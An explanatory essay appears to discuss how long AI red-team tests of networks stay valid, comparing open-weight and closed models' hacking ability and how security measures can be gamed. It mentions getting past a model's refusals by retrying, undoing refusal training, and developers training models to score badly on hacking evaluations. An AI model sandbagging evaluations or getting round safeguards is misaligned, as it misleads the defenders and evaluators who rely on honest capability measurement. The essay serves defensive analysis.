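| 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 10% | 48% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 96% |

Someone who had good reason to start at 70 percent can be quite confident about the next 20 years. That reason has to come from knowing why attacks fail. For example, writing code in a memory-safe language could provide it for memory flaws, but not for stolen passwords.

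Another approach is to combine protections so that we need less confidence in any one of them. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper describes British nuclear guidelines that never allowed planners to assume safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to add separate safety systems. Similarly, a clinic with good offline backups doesn't need to show that nobody will ever break into its network.

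### Testing against the next attackers

Defenders can test a network against next year's attackers, though not against those of 2036. AI companies often restrict access to their strongest models at first. If a clinic's network withstands an attack by one of these models, criminals with weaker models will probably fail too. The result should hold until criminals get an equivalent model, most likely an open-weight one, which anyone can download, modify and run without supervision.

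Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

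Other evaluators broadly agree. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, though they caution that some scores rest on few tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a much shorter gap for general ability. When the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old.

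If the institute's estimate holds for the next models, a successful defense vouches for the network for roughly four to seven months after the attacking model's release. The time that remains depends on when testing starts and how long it takes:

months left = months of access before release + gap − months spent testing

Suppose a hospital gets access to a model two months before its release, the gap is five months, and testing takes one month. The result is then good for six months. If the hospital instead starts testing on the release date and takes three months, the result is good for only two months.

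A gap of this size covers a modest increase in attackers' ability. Help Net Security reported that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Ten years would bring about 25 doublings, making the tasks more than 30 million times as long. The trend may not last that long, but no current test could simulate an attacker that much stronger.

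Defenders can renew the assurance by repeating the test with each new model. With a five-month gap and a test every three months, they would always have at least two months of assurance left. The test may help most when a model breaks in, because defenders then have months to respond before criminals can do the same. Organizations take about three months to fix half of the flaws that attackers are known to use, so four months of warning would be useful but tight. In an open letter in August, AI companies and other firms called this period the "defenders' window" and urged defenders to use it, as reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

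### What could lengthen or cancel the assurance

Developers of open-weight models could lengthen the window by making those models worse at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model only 64 days behind in general ability. If the change holds up, it should be further behind in hacking. But users can retrain a model they have downloaded, and the AI Security Institute warns that they can often easily undo training to refuse harmful requests. The institute also got around DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. An ability that a developer has removed may be harder to restore than one that the model merely refuses to use.

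The estimated window of four to seven months applies mainly to criminals who depend on open-weight models. Other attackers might not have to wait for one, because they could steal a restricted model, get around its safeguards through an ordinary account, or work for a government with a strong laboratory of its own.

It could also be wrong for the next generation. The institute says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the next gap could be longer or shorter. Large jumps also make any successful defense less reassuring. A network like the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy would have gone from stopping every attack by GPT-5.6 Sol to stopping none by GPT-6 Astra.

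Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. At that ratio, a defender who spent $10,000 on attacks with Opus 4.5 should expect criminals to be able to match those attacks later for about $220. Testers should therefore spend much more than criminals can spend today.

Even a good test can create new risks, because fixing a flaw it finds can reveal that flaw to attackers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM 5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned fixes into working exploits that needed one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A weaker model may therefore be able to exploit a flaw that only a stronger one could have found. Defenders with the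 stronger model would keep their advantage on that flaw only until the fix becomes public, unless users get the update at the same time.

A successful defense is also evidence only about the network as it was when testers attacked it. If the clinic installs a new booking system the following week, the result doesn't cover that system. Newly discovered flaws in existing software can also make the result outdated. In October 2026, critical flaws came out so quickly that people began calling the month "Black October." Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the rise in discoveries to take a long time to level off. Until it does, frequent retesting will matter more than any single result.

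### Evidence for lasting security

Since no test can include the attackers of the distant future, analysts have to look for signs that a defensive advantage will survive them.

| What to examine | If security is lasting | If defenders are buying time | Can analysts see it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Attacks keep failing as both sides spend more | Attackers gain as both sides spend more | Partly, by testing with larger budgets |
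| Stronger attackers | Each new model fails at the same barrier | Each new model gets further | Only as far ahead as the best restricted model |
| Classes of flaw | The design rules out whole classes | Defenders repair flaws one at a time | Yes, by inspecting the design |
| Weak defenders | Small clinics are safe with little effort | Only rich organizations are safe | Only for current attackers |

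In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more spending by both sides on the search for zero-days eventually favors defense. Testers can check whether a domain behaves this way by increasing the attacker's computing and the defender's repair work tenfold and seeing which side gains. They can't be sure the result would hold at a thousand times the budget.

To judge whether a defense will hold against stronger attackers, it is more useful to know how attacks failed than how many failed. Suppose three successive models all fail to complete a 32-step network takeover. If they get through 10, 17 and 25 steps, a later model will probably succeed. If they get through 10, 11 and 10 because all three get stuck at the same barrier, the defense may last, especially if engineers can explain why the barrier works.

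Repairing flaws one at a time tends to bring diminishing returns. In data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that appeared most often were fixed first, and each later repair helped less. A design that rules out a whole class of flaw removes the need to repair those flaws one by one, and analysts can inspect it before any attack. Such a design is probably the best advance evidence of lasting security, though it covers only that class and depends on assumptions that could fail, as SIKE's did.

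It is easy to see whether weak defenders are protected now, but hard to predict whether they will stay protected. A useful clue is how much their protection depends on their own effort. A clinic whose software updates itself and whose login system can't be fooled by a fake website is more likely to stay safe than one that relies on a careful technician to check every email. The technician may leave, and AI may write emails that no technician would question.

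### When a measure becomes a target

Any of these measures can become less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control behavior. Suppose hospitals suffer 100 break-ins a year and report 80 of them. The government then offers extra money to hospitals with few reported break-ins. If hospitals suffer 120 break-ins the next year but report only 48, the official count falls by 40 percent even though break-ins rose by 20 percent.

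A target can also replace the goal. Herley notes that if people define security as the number of guesses a password withstands, longer passwords are more secure by definition. But longer passwords may not reduce fraud at all if thieves trick people into revealing them instead of guessing them.

Aircraft certification has a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper describes certifiers who gave up on demonstrating the required failure rate for software and issued guidelines on good development practice instead. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers using a major safety standard still didn't agree on what following its recommended practices shows about a system's reliability. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million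 for a system 20 years earlier.

Tests with restricted models could degrade in the same way. If regulators required them, a company might choose a model it expected to withstand, or set a budget too small for a serious attack. Developers could also train open-weight models to score badly on the institute's 70 short tasks without making them much less useful to criminals. The measured gap would then lengthen, and defenders would overestimate how much time they had.

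Evaluators can make a security test harder to game by keeping some tasks secret, choosing the attacking model themselves and paying testers the same whether or not they break in. They can also compare the results with a measure that nobody has a reason to make look better than it is. If the share of clinics that withstand the required test rises from 60 to 95 percent but insurers keep paying as many claims for break-ins at those clinics, the clinics may have prepared only for the test, or attackers may have improved just as quickly.
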